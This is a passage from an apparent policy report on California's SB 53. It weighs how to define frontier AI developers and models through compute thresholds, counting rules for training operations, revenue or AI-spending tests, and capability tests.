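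Companies dislike this kind of divergence. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's government asking it to avoid rules that duplicate or are inconsistent with those of similar democratic governments. Anthropic, an early supporter of SB 53, would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The Reason Foundation wants states to keep their definitions of "frontier" aligned by following the same national and international standards.

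However, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold may count operations differently, so that a model is covered in one state and not in another. A developer whose total is 9.8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, depending on how it counts reinforcement learning, already faces that risk. A shared counting rule would reduce the inconsistency without changing any state's threshold. California is well placed to propose one because New York has already replaced its own definition with California's.

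### Combining the tests

The Carnegie Endowment points out that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies above both thresholds, so the law already combines tests. Adding a test with "and" narrows a law, because a company can escape by failing any one of the tests, while adding a test with "or" widens it.

There is a strong case for counting a frontier developer as large if either its revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI spending exceeds a similar amount. This would add the rich laboratory without sales and keep every company the law now covers, including the supermarket chain if it ever trains a frontier model. Replacing the revenue test with a spending test would exclude the chain, but it would also exclude companies with large revenue and modest AI budgets, which can easily afford to comply. The chain would not be a problem until about 2030, so a later review can deal with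 it.

For the definition of a frontier model, Arnold and Bernardo's LawAI comments recommend computation as the first filter, complemented by capability tests. A definition could cover every model above 10^26 operations, plus any model above 10^25 whose capabilities are no more than a year behind the best. The second part would cover a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet but miss R1 and QwQ-32B, which took less than 10^25 operations to train. Lowering the floor to 10^24 would cover them but require testing many more models. The EU avoids this choice because it can designate individual models.

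Arnold and Bernardo would judge a definition partly by how well it tracks risk and resists circumvention, two criteria that the five factors in SB 53 don't mention. A combined test does better than a single number on both, since a developer that kept its computation just under 10^26 could still be covered because of its test results. It does worse on simplicity and foresight.

Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. That purpose favours changes that bring in more information for little money. The spending alternative, a counting rule, and a clause fixing a model's status when training begins need only a few sentences in a bill and no new agency, so the Department could recommend all three in this report. A capability test needs people to run it, so the Department could ask the Legislature to decide who would do the testing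 before it writes a test into the definition.
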